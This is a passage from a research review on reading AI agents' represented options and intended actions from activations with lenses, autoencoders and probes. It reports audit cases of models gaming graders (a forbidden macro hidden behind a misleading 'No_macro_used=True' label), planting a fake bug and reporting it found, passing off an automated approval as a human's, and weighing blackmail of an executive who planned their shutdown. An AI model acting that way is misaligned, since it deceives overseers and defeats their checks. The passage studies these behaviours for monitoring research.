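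Global workspace theory, which gave the paper its title, offers a possible reason. The theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and other neuroscientists, holds that brain processes compete to post their results to a small shared store, whose contents become available for speech and deliberate reasoning. When the input is ambiguous, one interpretation should win abruptly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other. If rival actions compete in the same way, a readout from the later layers will mostly contain the winning action.

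The blended input contained countries rather than actions, though, and the model can represent two concepts when asked to. When it was told to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When one of the two tasks was arithmetic, the answer and the other concept almost never appeared at the same token. None of the paper's experiments had the model compare several possible tool calls, so it is unknown which of these patterns an agent's options would follow.

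### From words to sentences

A list of single words does not say how the words belong together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce short texts instead. They use two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description $z$. The second copy, cut off at the layer that the activation came from, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

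$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \big\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The second copy learns by ordinary regression. The first learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A description that allows a good reconstruction should contain much of what the activation contains.

This formula doesn't require readable English, and some early runs drifted into garbled text. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of text passages, written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this training, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. Translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them reduces accuracy only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to be communicating in a code.

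The descriptions have led auditors to things they were not looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This led the auditors to faulty training data in which foreign prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not. In another test, an AI auditor had to work out why a model behaved oddly. The model's developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that grade answers during training, and to hide this. Auditors with the autoencoder could find this cause without access to the training data, while sparse features did not reliably help. The autoencoder had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model and so inherited what that model had learned about the flaws.

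Both methods describe whatever the activation happens to contain. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, aim at something narrower, a complete list of the instructions a model represents while it writes. They record the activations at the last 128 tokens of a response from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. A small trained component converts these activations into inputs for a lightly modified copy of the same model, which then writes a bulleted list. The copy first learns from correct lists. After that it writes several lists for each response, another language model judges them, and reinforcement learning favours the lists with the highest reward:

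$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{hallucination} - \text{length penalty}$$

Coverage is the share of true instructions that the list contains, and hallucination is the share of listed items with no support. Missing an instruction is worse than inventing one, because an auditor can see and check an invented item.

On 1,000 test prompts, PRISM recovered 76.7% of the instructions, and 2.0% of its items were unsupported. Half of these prompts contained an instruction planted in a document or a goal the model was told to conceal. PRISM recovered 76.0% of those hidden instructions on average. GPT-5.5, given only the text of the response, recovered 54.6%, so a good part of the information could be recovered without the model's activations. The 2.0% figure relies on a lenient standard, since an item counts as supported if anything in the prompt or the response backs it up. Gressel and colleagues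 acknowledge that this can let through plausible guesses based on the response.

PRISM would be of limited use for the sales agent because nobody instructed the agent to log in. It also reads the response after the model has written it. However, it can recover instructions that the model rejects. Qwen followed none of 1,500 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. The labels record the instructions in the prompt whether or not the model followed them, so PRISM's output does not distinguish refused instructions from followed ones.

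### Actions that a readout named

The table lists the reported cases that come closest to reading an option. The "oracle lens" in the second row is an extension of the Jacobian lens that outputs phrases. A trained model proposes short phrases, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the sum of the directions for those phrases is close to the activation.

| Situation and method | What the readout contained | What the model did |
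|---|---|---|
| Chance to blackmail an executive, Sonnet 4.5, Jacobian lens | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" | No blackmail in 180 runs |
| Same emails, Haiku 4.5, oracle lens | "blackmail him by revealing", "personal leverage over him" | Not reported |
| Request for an odd number with a reward for even ones, Opus 4.6, autoencoder | Both odd and even answers, with no commitment to either | Almost always gave an even number |
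| Failed search for a software bug, Opus 4.6, Jacobian lens | "panic", then "fake" | Decided to plant a bug and report it as found |
| Task that forbids macros, Claude Mythos Preview, autoencoder | A label in the code as a trick to mislead a grader | Used a macro and added the label "No_macro_used=True" |

In the last two rows, the readout describes an action the model took. It adds a motive or judgement that the model left out, which an auditor would want to know, but it does not reveal an alternative action.

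The blackmail case is the best candidate for an option that the model represented and did not take. The model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns from some emails that an executive is having an affair, and from others that the same executive plans to shut the assistant down that day. To see blackmail as an option, it has to combine these two facts. While the model reads about the affair, the lens lists "leverage" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". The words in the table come from the last position before the model's reply.

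Sonnet 4.5 was capable of blackmail. In its written reasoning, it identified the situation as a test in 71% of runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", from its activations. After that, it called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Because the experiment removed words for testing but not words for coercion, it does not establish that "leverage" represented something the model could do. The list before the reply also contains "assassination" and "murder", which an assistant with an email account could hardly carry out. The unaltered model often began its reasoning by calling the situation a test of its ethics, so a reader of that reasoning would probably have learned of the temptation too.

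The odd-number case is the only one in which the researchers report that a readout showed a model weighing two answers. Without the reward, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user asked. When its instructions included a line rewarding even numbers, it nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the difference into a steering vector and added it at one token of the prompt, odd answers became much more common. This supports what the description says about the reward, but no comparable test supports its claim that the model was undecided. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and did not reappear through Anthropic's public interface. The request named one option and the reward line implied the other, so the autoencoder did not discover an option that nobody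 had foreseen.

### Telling a concept from an intended action

If "delete" appeared in a readout from the sales agent, the agent might be planning to delete a table. It might equally suspect that someone has deleted the figure it needs, or have just read the word in a log. An option has a subject, an action and usually an object, and a list of words doesn't show how these are connected. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the lens's limitations. Readings of "spider", "legs" and "eight" show that the three concepts are present but not how the model relates them.

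Their own audits contain clear examples. In one, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results, and the lens listed "fake" and "fraud" while the model read them. In another, Opus 4.6 had a helper program approve one of its actions and presented the approval as a human's. The lens listed the same two words, though they now referred to the model's own deception rather than someone else's. In a third audit, a tool returned a wrong value and the model silently replaced it with the right one. The lens had listed "hiding" before the tool returned anything. The researchers attribute this to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private.

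A concept can also enter the readout just because the prompt contains it. In most trials, a concept appeared when the prompt named it without telling the model to think about it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. An operator who writes "never log in with another person's password" might therefore cause the reading that a monitor watches for. Related words can appear too. When the model read a list of animals, the lens soon listed animals that had not appeared yet. By the same mechanism, "delete" could appear in the readout of an agent that is only thinking about copying and renaming files.

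Such words can also come from training. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had been trained on documents about cheating on programming tasks, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. "Fake", "secretly" and similar words appeared in readings taken at the start of its replies to ordinary programming requests. The researchers treat these readings as signs of a deceptive disposition, but the readings could also reflect a learned association between programming and the subject of the documents.

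One reply from defenders of these methods is that the timing of a reading helps to interpret it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which a tool reported 492 as the answer to a sum and Opus 4.6 told the user 491, the correct answer, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the network's sparse features supported their account that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool.

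Researchers can also test whether the words they read merely echo the prompt by changing the activations. Exchanging "repeat" and "switch" reversed a choice, so those words affected the choice. For the sales agent, a researcher could remove "password" from the activations and check whether log-ins become rarer over many runs. Like sampling, this test gives no information about an option that the agent always rejects.

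Phrases seem to offer a more direct solution, since "blackmail him by revealing" contains an action, an object and a means, though it has no subject. When the oracle lens could use longer phrases, one it produced was "The blackmail attempt focuses on the executive's personal life", which could be a plan or a summary of the plot.

Longer descriptions are also harder to check. The autoencoder's descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and the rate of these errors did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean history, a description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Removing a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not consistently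 enough to test individual statements. All these checks compare descriptions with the text, but there is nothing to compare with a statement such as "the model is weighing both answers". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the first copy of the model could draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. They also asked Opus 4.5 to focus the starting summaries on what a language model must be "thinking about", which may have encouraged descriptions that sound like deliberation.

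The autoencoder can also miss things. In some runs of a version of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of activations next to those sentences did not include the suspicion. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and could run continuously.

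### Using the lens to place a probe

A more modest use of the lens is to find where a probe will work. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as agents in a grid world. For GPT-OSS-20B, they collected 446 tokens about direction, such as "left" and its translations. They defined "loudness" as the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to these tokens at a particular layer and token position. To label each position, they cut off the agent's reasoning there and forced it to name a move. They then trained probes to predict that move.

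The probes were more accurate where the lens was loud. A linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B, trained on randomly chosen tokens, predicted the move 75% of the time at the loudest tokens and 66% at random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The relationship held when the researchers left out direction words and the tokens next to them. Loudness for words about the grid's layout did not predict how well the direction probes worked, so the lens was not just picking out tokens that carry more information of every kind.

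The lens did badly at identifying the move. When Dimofte and colleagues took its highest-rated direction as the prediction, it was right 27% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33% for Qwen. At the layer where a probe could usually recover the move, the lens showed little more than that the agent was representing directions. The evidence covers one environment and one kind of information, since the layout of the grid was too hard to decode to serve as a second test. But it directly measures the gap between detecting a topic and identifying an action, which was large in this case.

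An operator could combine the two tools in the same way. The lens would check every token for a list of words about credentials, and a probe would examine the tokens where those words appeared strongly. The list can be broad, so the operator doesn't have to predict the exact command. The probe still needs labelled examples of the options it must distinguish, such as reading about a password, rejecting its use and preparing to log in with it.

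## Whether a probe reads the agent's options or only its prompt

Suppose a probe on the sales agent gives the log-in a high score. A text search of the transcript for the word "password" would also flag it, without any access to the model. The agent's prompt contains the user's request, the tool descriptions and everything the agent has read. A probe that only picks up this text doesn't show what the agent has noticed.

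A model computes its activations from its prompt and its fixed weights, so, as Sion points out, they can't hold anything about the situation that the prompt leaves out. Whether a probe reads the agent's options or only its prompt therefore depends on how much work it takes to get from the text to what the probe finds. Finding the word "password" takes almost none, but working out that a password in one file opens a server named in another takes several steps. If a simple probe finds that conclusion in the activations and no simple reader finds it in the text, the model has probably taken those steps itself.

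Sion's experiments show how easily a prompt can reveal the answer a probe is meant to find. The probe was first meant to identify the state where the unchosen route ended. In all 300 pilot worlds, this state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it by comparing numbers. Sion switched to a state halfway along the route and ran a preregistered test on 293 pairs of worlds. The probe identified the right state in both worlds for 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a simple classifier given seven features of the text and the model's choice. Sion later found that the probe could not identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is weak evidence about Gemma. The text classifier was still needed to show how much of the answer was available from the wording alone. Mendi and Bent also compared their probes with a text classifier. They chose the layer using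 only the training data, because picking the best of dozens of layers on the test data overstates a probe's accuracy.

### One vector for each tool

The most thoroughly checked reading of an agent's tools is in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, by Zekun Wu and colleagues. They read which tool a model will call, rather than whether it will call one at all. For each tool $i$, they take two or three requests that should lead to it, record the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token of each prompt, and average:

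$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i^{(j)}$$

The result is a "tool vector". To read a new request, the researchers find the tool vector closest in direction to the request's activation. This requires no training beyond the averaging. With 15 invented tools, such as a weather service, a calculator and an email program, the closest vector belonged to the right tool for 94–98% of requests. This was an easy test, because the researchers had written each request to fit one tool.

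The same vectors can change which tool the model calls. To switch it from one tool to another, the researchers steer it with the difference between the two tools' vectors, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. They do this once, at the last token of a prompt that ends partway through a tool call, just after the quotation mark that opens the tool's name. With $\alpha = 0.7$, eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote the target tool's name in 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without steering, they named the target in at most 1%. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs. An earlier abstract of the paper reported 77–100%. The current version counts a switch only if the model writes the complete name, which matters because some names begin the same way.

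A push at the last layer can change only the first token the model writes. Four of the 15 tools have names that start with "get". If the push is from the weather tool to the news tool, the model writes "get", as it would have anyway, and then finishes the name of the weather tool. At most 165 of the 210 pairs can switch under this limit, and 161 to 163 did in the three strongest models. With 150 tools, where many names share a first word, the success rate fell to 20–25% in the three models tested. Most of the targets also made no sense for the request, so these figures measure control over the name the model writes, not whether the model represented the target as a workable option.

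### What the request alone gives away

A request for tomorrow's weather in Oslo is enough to identify the weather tool. To find out how much of the reading came from the request alone, Wu and colleagues ran the same procedure with a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a sentence into a vector. The encoder received only the request, without the tool list or the model's activations.

On the Berkeley benchmark, the encoder found the right tool 81% of the time, while readings from three instruction-tuned models found it 53–74% of the time. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, wrote the right tool's name for only 3% of requests, but its activations gave the right tool for 75%. This gap is weak evidence that the model had identified the right tool but could not name it, because the encoder did slightly better than the activations without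 ever having seen a tool list.

A harder benchmark, MetaTool, offers ten similar tools for each request. The table gives results for three models, with readings from the last layer.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, tool vectors | 72% | 43% | 77% |
| Right tool, encoder that sees only the request | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model's wrong choices named by tool vectors | 156 of 274 | 62 of 282 | 104 of 227 |
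| Model's wrong choices named by the encoder | 73 of 274 | 67 of 282 | 67 of 227 |
| Shuffled list: reading matches the model's answer for that order | 172 | 76 | 92 |
| Shuffled list: reading matches its answer for the other order | 75 | 76 | 80 |

The top two rows can't show whether a method reads the model or only the request, because reading either one well would reveal the right tool. The model's mistakes are more informative because the request doesn't point to them. For Gemma, the tool vectors named over half of the model's wrong choices, more than the researchers got by picking the tool whose description was closest to the request (106) or by using readings from Llama (94). For Llama, picking the closest description named almost as many wrong choices as the tool vectors did (97 against 104). For Qwen, picking the closest description did much better than the tool vectors.

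The shuffling test is the cleanest of these. The researchers gave each model the same request and the same ten tools in two different orders, and kept the requests on which the model's choice changed. Suppose the model picks tool A under one order and tool B under the other. A probe that uses only the request and the set of tools predicts the same tool both times. If it predicts A, it matches the model's choice for the same order once and its choice for the other order once, so the two counts must be equal. For Gemma, the probe matched the choice for the same order 172 times and the choice for the other order 75 times, so Gemma's activations carried information about its choice that the request and the set of tools did not supply. The gap remained when the researchers counted only trials in which the model's choice came later in the list than the alternative. Qwen's counts were equal, and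 Llama's did not differ enough to meet the criterion set in advance. In the middle layers, no model met it.

Qwen's result may reflect a problem with the measurement method. At the last layer, its similarities to the ten tool vectors were nearly tied, with a median gap of 0.0003 between the top two, compared with 0.063 for Gemma. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the prompt and measured there, Qwen passed in a middle layer, with counts of 128 and 77. They tried this only after seeing the first results, so the pass is a reason to run another test and doesn't count as a second success.

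A benchmark can also leak answers in less obvious ways. Wu and colleagues found that a model was more likely to call the wrong tool when its activation was about equally close to two tool vectors. On the Berkeley benchmark, the difference in closeness, or gap, ranked wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. But some tools there had no spare example requests, so the researchers built those vectors from the tools' descriptions. On lists where only one tool had examples, the gap was usually wide and the models almost never made a mistake. Checking only whether a list had two or more tools with examples, without using the model, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within the lists that had two or more, the gap's AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63.

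### Evidence that the model contributes something

A push along a tool vector could work only by raising the score of the tool's name. Every token has a direction in the last layer that makes the model more likely to write it, and pushing along that direction is much like writing the answer for the model. Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of push, layer by layer, in three models. Near the last layer, the name's direction switched at least as many calls as the tool vectors did, and removing it from the tool vectors left at most 2 of 210 switches. In the middle of the network, the tool vectors did better. They switched 51 to 140 pairs on the original tool list and four reformatted versions of it, while the name's direction switched 2 to 63. When the name's direction was removed from the tool vectors there, 92–100% of the switches remained.

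So the tool vectors in the middle layers contain something that the network uses to select a tool, but it could still be the topic of the request. The vector for the email tool is an average over requests about email, and pushing a model towards "this request is about email" will make it call the email tool.

Airline customer service partly avoids this problem, because all its requests concern the same topic. The researchers recorded activations just before each tool name in multi-turn conversations from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark on which Gong and colleagues tested their tool-call vector. They trained a linear probe to predict which of five to nine common tools the model was about to call. Across five models, the probe was right 61–89% of the time. Always guessing the most frequent tool was right 22–38% of the time, probes trained on shuffled labels 8–25%,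 and probes given random numbers in place of activations 18–42%. The researchers also replaced the tool names with arbitrary codes. A probe trained under one set of codes worked just as well when they reassigned every code to a different tool, so it was not recognising names. Steering between airline tools succeeded in 52% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44% for Qwen 3 4B.

The earlier abstract said that the airline probe ruled out topic as an explanation. The current version rightly makes a narrower claim. The test sets contained only 24 to 59 calls, and beating shuffled labels or random numbers doesn't show that a probe predicts the next call better than someone reading the conversation could. For example, a reader can guess the next call when a customer has just confirmed a cancellation.

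One small experiment comes closer to testing whether a probe reads options, because it changes the available tools but keeps the request the same. The researchers took one request for each of the 15 invented tools and deleted the requested tool from the list. In 35 cases across three models, the model named another tool on the list instead. Last-layer readings taken after the deletion identified the replacement in 22 of them. The activations therefore respond to the tool list as well as to the request.

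The readings taken before the deletion may matter more for a monitor. The preferred tool was still on the list then, so the closest of the other 14 vectors should belong to the model's second choice, if the activation contains one. That vector matched the tool the model later fell back on in only 7 of 35 cases. Chance would give two or three, so the activation may contain a trace of the fallback, but the match is too weak to treat the runner-up in such a reading as an option the model is considering.

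### Links between tool calls

The sales agent's log-in would use a password that an earlier tool call had returned. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) looked for this kind of link in Qwen3-32B as it handled customer requests for a simulated shop. They linked one call to a later one if the first call's output supplied an argument of the second. For example, one call might return a customer number that the next uses to look up an order. The probe was given the activations at the end of both calls and had to predict whether they were linked. The test covered 1,129 pairs of calls, of which 286 were linked.

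| What the classifier receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.869 |
| Text overlap, tool names and position | 0.830 |
| Tool names and position | 0.823 |
| Position in the sequence of calls | 0.792 |
| Activations, with shuffled labels (average of 500 runs) | 0.491 |

The shuffled-label control shows that the probe's accuracy isn't merely the result of being flexible enough to fit any labels. The baselines in the rows above it come closer to the probe. A classifier using five numbers that describe where the two calls stand in the sequence reaches 0.792, and one that also uses text overlap and tool names achieves about nine-tenths of the probe's margin over guessing. The probe's remaining advantage of 0.039 is small but statistically reliable. Sun and Kazakov also made their labels by matching strings between outputs and arguments, so a program that applied the same rule to the transcript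 would score a perfect 1.0. The result therefore shows at most that the network has put links already present in the transcript into a form that a linear probe can read.

Two further results suggest that it has. For indirect links, where one call feeds another through a third, the probe reached 0.986 and position alone 0.823, although the unlinked pairs in that comparison may have been easier to recognise. The researchers also found that replacing one identifier in a tool result with another valid one barely changed the links the probe found, while emptying the result changed them clearly. This would be expected if the probe follows which call feeds which and ignores the particular values. However, a later call would have needed only 32 of the 120 replaced identifiers, so the small effect of replacing them is weak evidence. On a benchmark where the model writes its whole plan in one go, the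 order of the calls was enough to identify the indirect links, and the activations added nothing.

Sun and Kazakov then copied activations between 80 pairs of runs that differed in one link. The change at the earlier call shifted the reading at a later one by about 0.008, but did not alter the agent's next tool call in any run. All these links join calls that the agent made. The log-in that never happens has no second call whose activations a probe could read.

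### Crossing availability with choice

Comparing requests with and without a suitable tool isn't enough to tell whether a probe reads the tool's availability or the agent's choice to use it, because agents usually use a suitable tool when they have one. These invented results for 1,000 requests show the problem.

| | Model calls a tool | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable tool is available | 450 | 50 |
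| No suitable tool is available | 10 | 490 |

A probe that perfectly detects the coming call, but does not detect availability at all, would still give the right answer about availability in 450 + 490 = 940 of the 1,000 cases. Its AUROC would also be 0.94, high enough for a paper to claim that activations encode which tools are available. Yet it would miss all 50 cases in which the model had a suitable tool and did not call it, which are the cases that resemble the log-in. It would also give a false positive in all 10 cases where the model called a tool that could not help. If the researcher instead collected 250 runs for each of the four combinations of availability and call, the same probe would be right exactly half the time, while the accuracy of a true availability probe would not drop.

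Probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test can respond to the prompt's format instead, as Devbunova (2026) showed in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. A probe trained this way labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests once they had been rewritten in benchmark format, and labelled none of the conversational test items as tests. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, it labelled 7.2% of the rewritten ordinary requests and 100% of the conversational test items as tests. Even this probe may have detected the source of the text rather than its purpose, because all the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats and the tests came from other sources.

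No published study of a tool-calling language model seems to have filled all four cells of the table, so this test remains a proposal, though parts of it exist. *Internal Planning in Language Models* covers the right-hand column in a graph puzzle by comparing an unused correct path with a decoy. Sion's pairs of worlds cover the same column for a forced choice between two routes. For tools, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide requests in *RealControlBench* where the right response is to call a tool, ask for missing information, or decline because no tool fits. A model that responds correctly to these requests fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells.

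The other two cells take more effort. To get runs in which a model has a workable tool and doesn't use it, the researcher can add a better tool or a rule against using the first one. The rule must appear in every cell, or the probe will learn to detect the rule. Good models rarely call a tool that can't work, but the models that Yin and colleagues trained for tool use invented tools in most such cases and could supply plenty of these runs. Steering a model into these cells would be a poor substitute, because the added vector would be in the activations that the probe reads.

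The wording of the prompts also has to vary. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built 36 directions for "this is a test" from the same tasks, changing only the sentences that framed them. Two directions built from the same framing and different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37. Probe scores rose steeply with model size under one framing and fell under another. In Noël's analysis, adding framings could improve a comparison between models, while adding test items could hardly improve it. An administrator's password can turn up in a configuration file, a chat message or a line of code, so a probe trained only on the configuration file examples may detect that file type rather than the option the password gives the agent.

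### Options the agent must infer, and options it does not have

Even with all four cells filled, a probe can pass by detecting the name of a tool in the tool list. To exclude this, the researcher has to make the option follow from a combination of facts that are individually harmless. Suppose one file gives the password for an account called Billing, and a directory lists two accounts on the database server, with Billing as an administrator and Audit as an ordinary user. The agent could log in as an administrator. A second version of the prompt swaps the two names in the directory, so the same password opens only an ordinary account. Both versions contain the same words equally often. The task needs only a routine query and a rule forbids borrowed passwords, so the agent should act the same way in both. A word search, or a probe that detects only what the agent chooses to do, would then be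 right half the time. The researcher would need many such pairs, varying the names and which account the password belongs to, so that no fixed phrase such as "Billing: administrator" predicts the answer.

Sion used another safeguard that would work here. The activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so if the password comes before the directory, the activations at the password are identical in both versions. A classifier given only those activations and the agent's choice must give the same answer for both versions, so it is right on one and scores 50%. Accuracy above 50% at the end of the prompt must therefore come from text after the password and, if the names are varied, from combining the two facts. Sion's reading of the unchosen route scored 0.521 in this condition.

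If a pair counts as a success only when both answers are right, a probe with no real information can still succeed 50% of the time by luck, rather than the expected 25%. This happens when the probe tends to give opposite answers to the two versions, because each pair is then either entirely right or entirely wrong. In Sion's simulations of this situation, testing against 25% produced a false discovery every time. Sion therefore scored single worlds against 50%.

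A probe's failure is informative only if the probe could have succeeded. Sion required it to identify a labelled state on the chosen route at least 80% of the time. The first attempt reached only 39.9%, so Sion set aside that attempt's result on the unchosen route. A later attempt with more data and a better layer reached 88.6%. For the sales agent, the equivalent check would be whether a probe can tell that the permitted query will work. The test also has to be large, since Sion estimated that 600 more groups of worlds would have had only about a 35% chance of confirming an effect as small as 0.521.

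A second language model reading the transcript could also solve the Billing puzzle, but its answer would show what follows from the text. The probe would still be useful because it is meant to show whether this agent has drawn that conclusion, and the difference between the two is largest when the agent is wrong.

If the administrator changes the password but the transcript doesn't mention it, the agent's activations stay the same, and a probe that reads represented options should still report the log-in as open. In a more useful case, a long log includes a notice that all the administrators' passwords changed that morning. A careful reader would conclude that the log-in will fail, but an agent that overlooked the notice still represents the log-in as open.

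To label these cases, the researcher needs evidence of the agent's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe or the server. The researcher could copy the run at that point and give the copy a new task that requires and permits the log-in. If the copy tries the old password, the agent had probably overlooked the notice, and if it asks for a new one, the agent had probably taken the notice in. The same prompt always produces the same activations, so the researcher would need many prompts, some with a prominent notice and some with a buried one. If a probe trained on cases where belief and fact agree is reading the agent's beliefs, its output should then reflect the agent's mistakes. If its output instead matches what a careful reader would conclude from the prompt, it is reading the text. The labels would be imperfect because the new task might prompt the copy to search the log again.

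An agent can also try something impossible without believing that it will work. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes three moves by GPT-OSS-20B into a wall. When the researchers asked the model separately about the same position, it correctly said the way was blocked. These moves belong in the same cell of the table as a log-in with an expired password, but a probe for represented options should not detect an open option in them. A researcher would therefore have to label the two kinds separately.

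## Whether what is represented governs the action, and when the choice settles

Even if a probe passes all these tests and shows that the sales agent represents the log-in as open to it, the operator would still not know whether the agent is any more likely to log in. Information can be present in a network's activations without affecting what the network does. The agent may also not have chosen yet when the probe reads its activations, because the choice may form later, in the reasoning the agent writes before it acts.

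Results on these two possibilities seem to conflict. Probes can often read a model's decision to call a tool before the model has written any reasoning, and a single vector can reverse that decision. In grid worlds, where an agent has to choose a direction, the choice develops during the reasoning, and researchers have had little success changing it through the activations.

### Needing a tool and calling one

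A model's need for a tool is a good test case because researchers can measure it separately from whether the model calls the tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* measures this need with the When2Tool benchmark. Its tasks range from 20 + 20 to sums in the trillions, from the capital of France to facts about invented places, and from a one-line program to one that loops 20 times. The researchers first have the model attempt each task without tools. Any task it fails counts as needing a tool for that model.

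They then train a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt. On 2,250 other tasks, the probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models' behaviour followed the need much less closely. On 750 easy tasks, most of which models can do without tools, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

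The researchers' most striking example comes from two Llama models told to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.1% to 47.9% in the 70-billion one, although the probes still had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94. However, the models often wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, so they seem to have had trouble carrying out a decision rather than ignoring the information when making it.

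The researchers use the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe predicts that no tool is needed, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it begins by stating that the model needs one. Averaged over the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The best alternative with similar accuracy, based on prompting or reasoning, reduced calls by only 4.2%. Llama-3.1-8B lost much more accuracy than the average, falling from 79.5% to 69.7%. Asking the model whether it could manage without a tool worked less well than using the probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B got 87.1% of tasks right when tool use was based on its own answer and 90.4% when it was based on the probe.

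The activations therefore contain useful information about whether a tool is needed that the models' behaviour does not fully reflect. The claim in the paper's title that the models "already know" when they need a tool is less certain, because a probe could be responding to how hard a task looks, as with a multiplication in the trillions. The researchers trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one threshold it led to 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 tool calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 for the probe trained on need. They acknowledge that this comparison does not rule out surface cues.

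*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* compares whether a model needs a tool with whether that same model calls one. The researchers had four models attempt 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times each without tools. A problem counted as needing a tool if the model got it wrong at least once. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it. On the arithmetic problems, needing the tool and calling it were only loosely related.

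| Model | Called the calculator when it needed it | Called it when it did not | Calls that did not match the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

On the factual questions, the mismatch was between 30.8% and 41.8%. The strict definition of need inflates these figures somewhat, since a model that solves a problem nine times out of ten and answers it directly counts as a mismatch.

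The researchers trained one probe to predict need and another to predict the call. Both worked well on arithmetic for most of the models. The need probe was weaker on factual questions, probably because it is hard to tell how difficult a question is from its wording. The two probes' directions partly lined up in some middle layers and at earlier tokens. They were almost at right angles at the last token in the late layers, where the model produces its next word. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them at the final layer was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

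This angle may only restate the mismatch that the researchers use it to explain. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles by default. Need and calls are only loosely related in the models' behaviour, so probes trained on these two labels would probably point in different directions however the network used the information.

A second analysis has a similar weakness. The researchers compared the true need, the need probe's output and the model's action for each question. In most mismatches, the probe was right about the need and the model acted against it, often when the probe was very confident. They conclude that models recognise the need but fail to act on it. But they had trained the probe to output the true need, so it was likely to be right more often than the model's actions were. The comparison shows that the model contained information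 about the need, but calling that information the model's own assessment requires further argument.

Steering could supply that argument. When the researchers pushed activations along the call probe's direction, they corrected 94.5–100% of the mismatched arithmetic cases and 66.2–99.1% of the factual ones. They did not push along the need direction, arguing that no output shows what the model internally assesses. The effect on tool calls would still have been worth measuring, because if a strong push towards "needs a tool" left the calls unchanged, that would be good evidence that this information does not govern the action.

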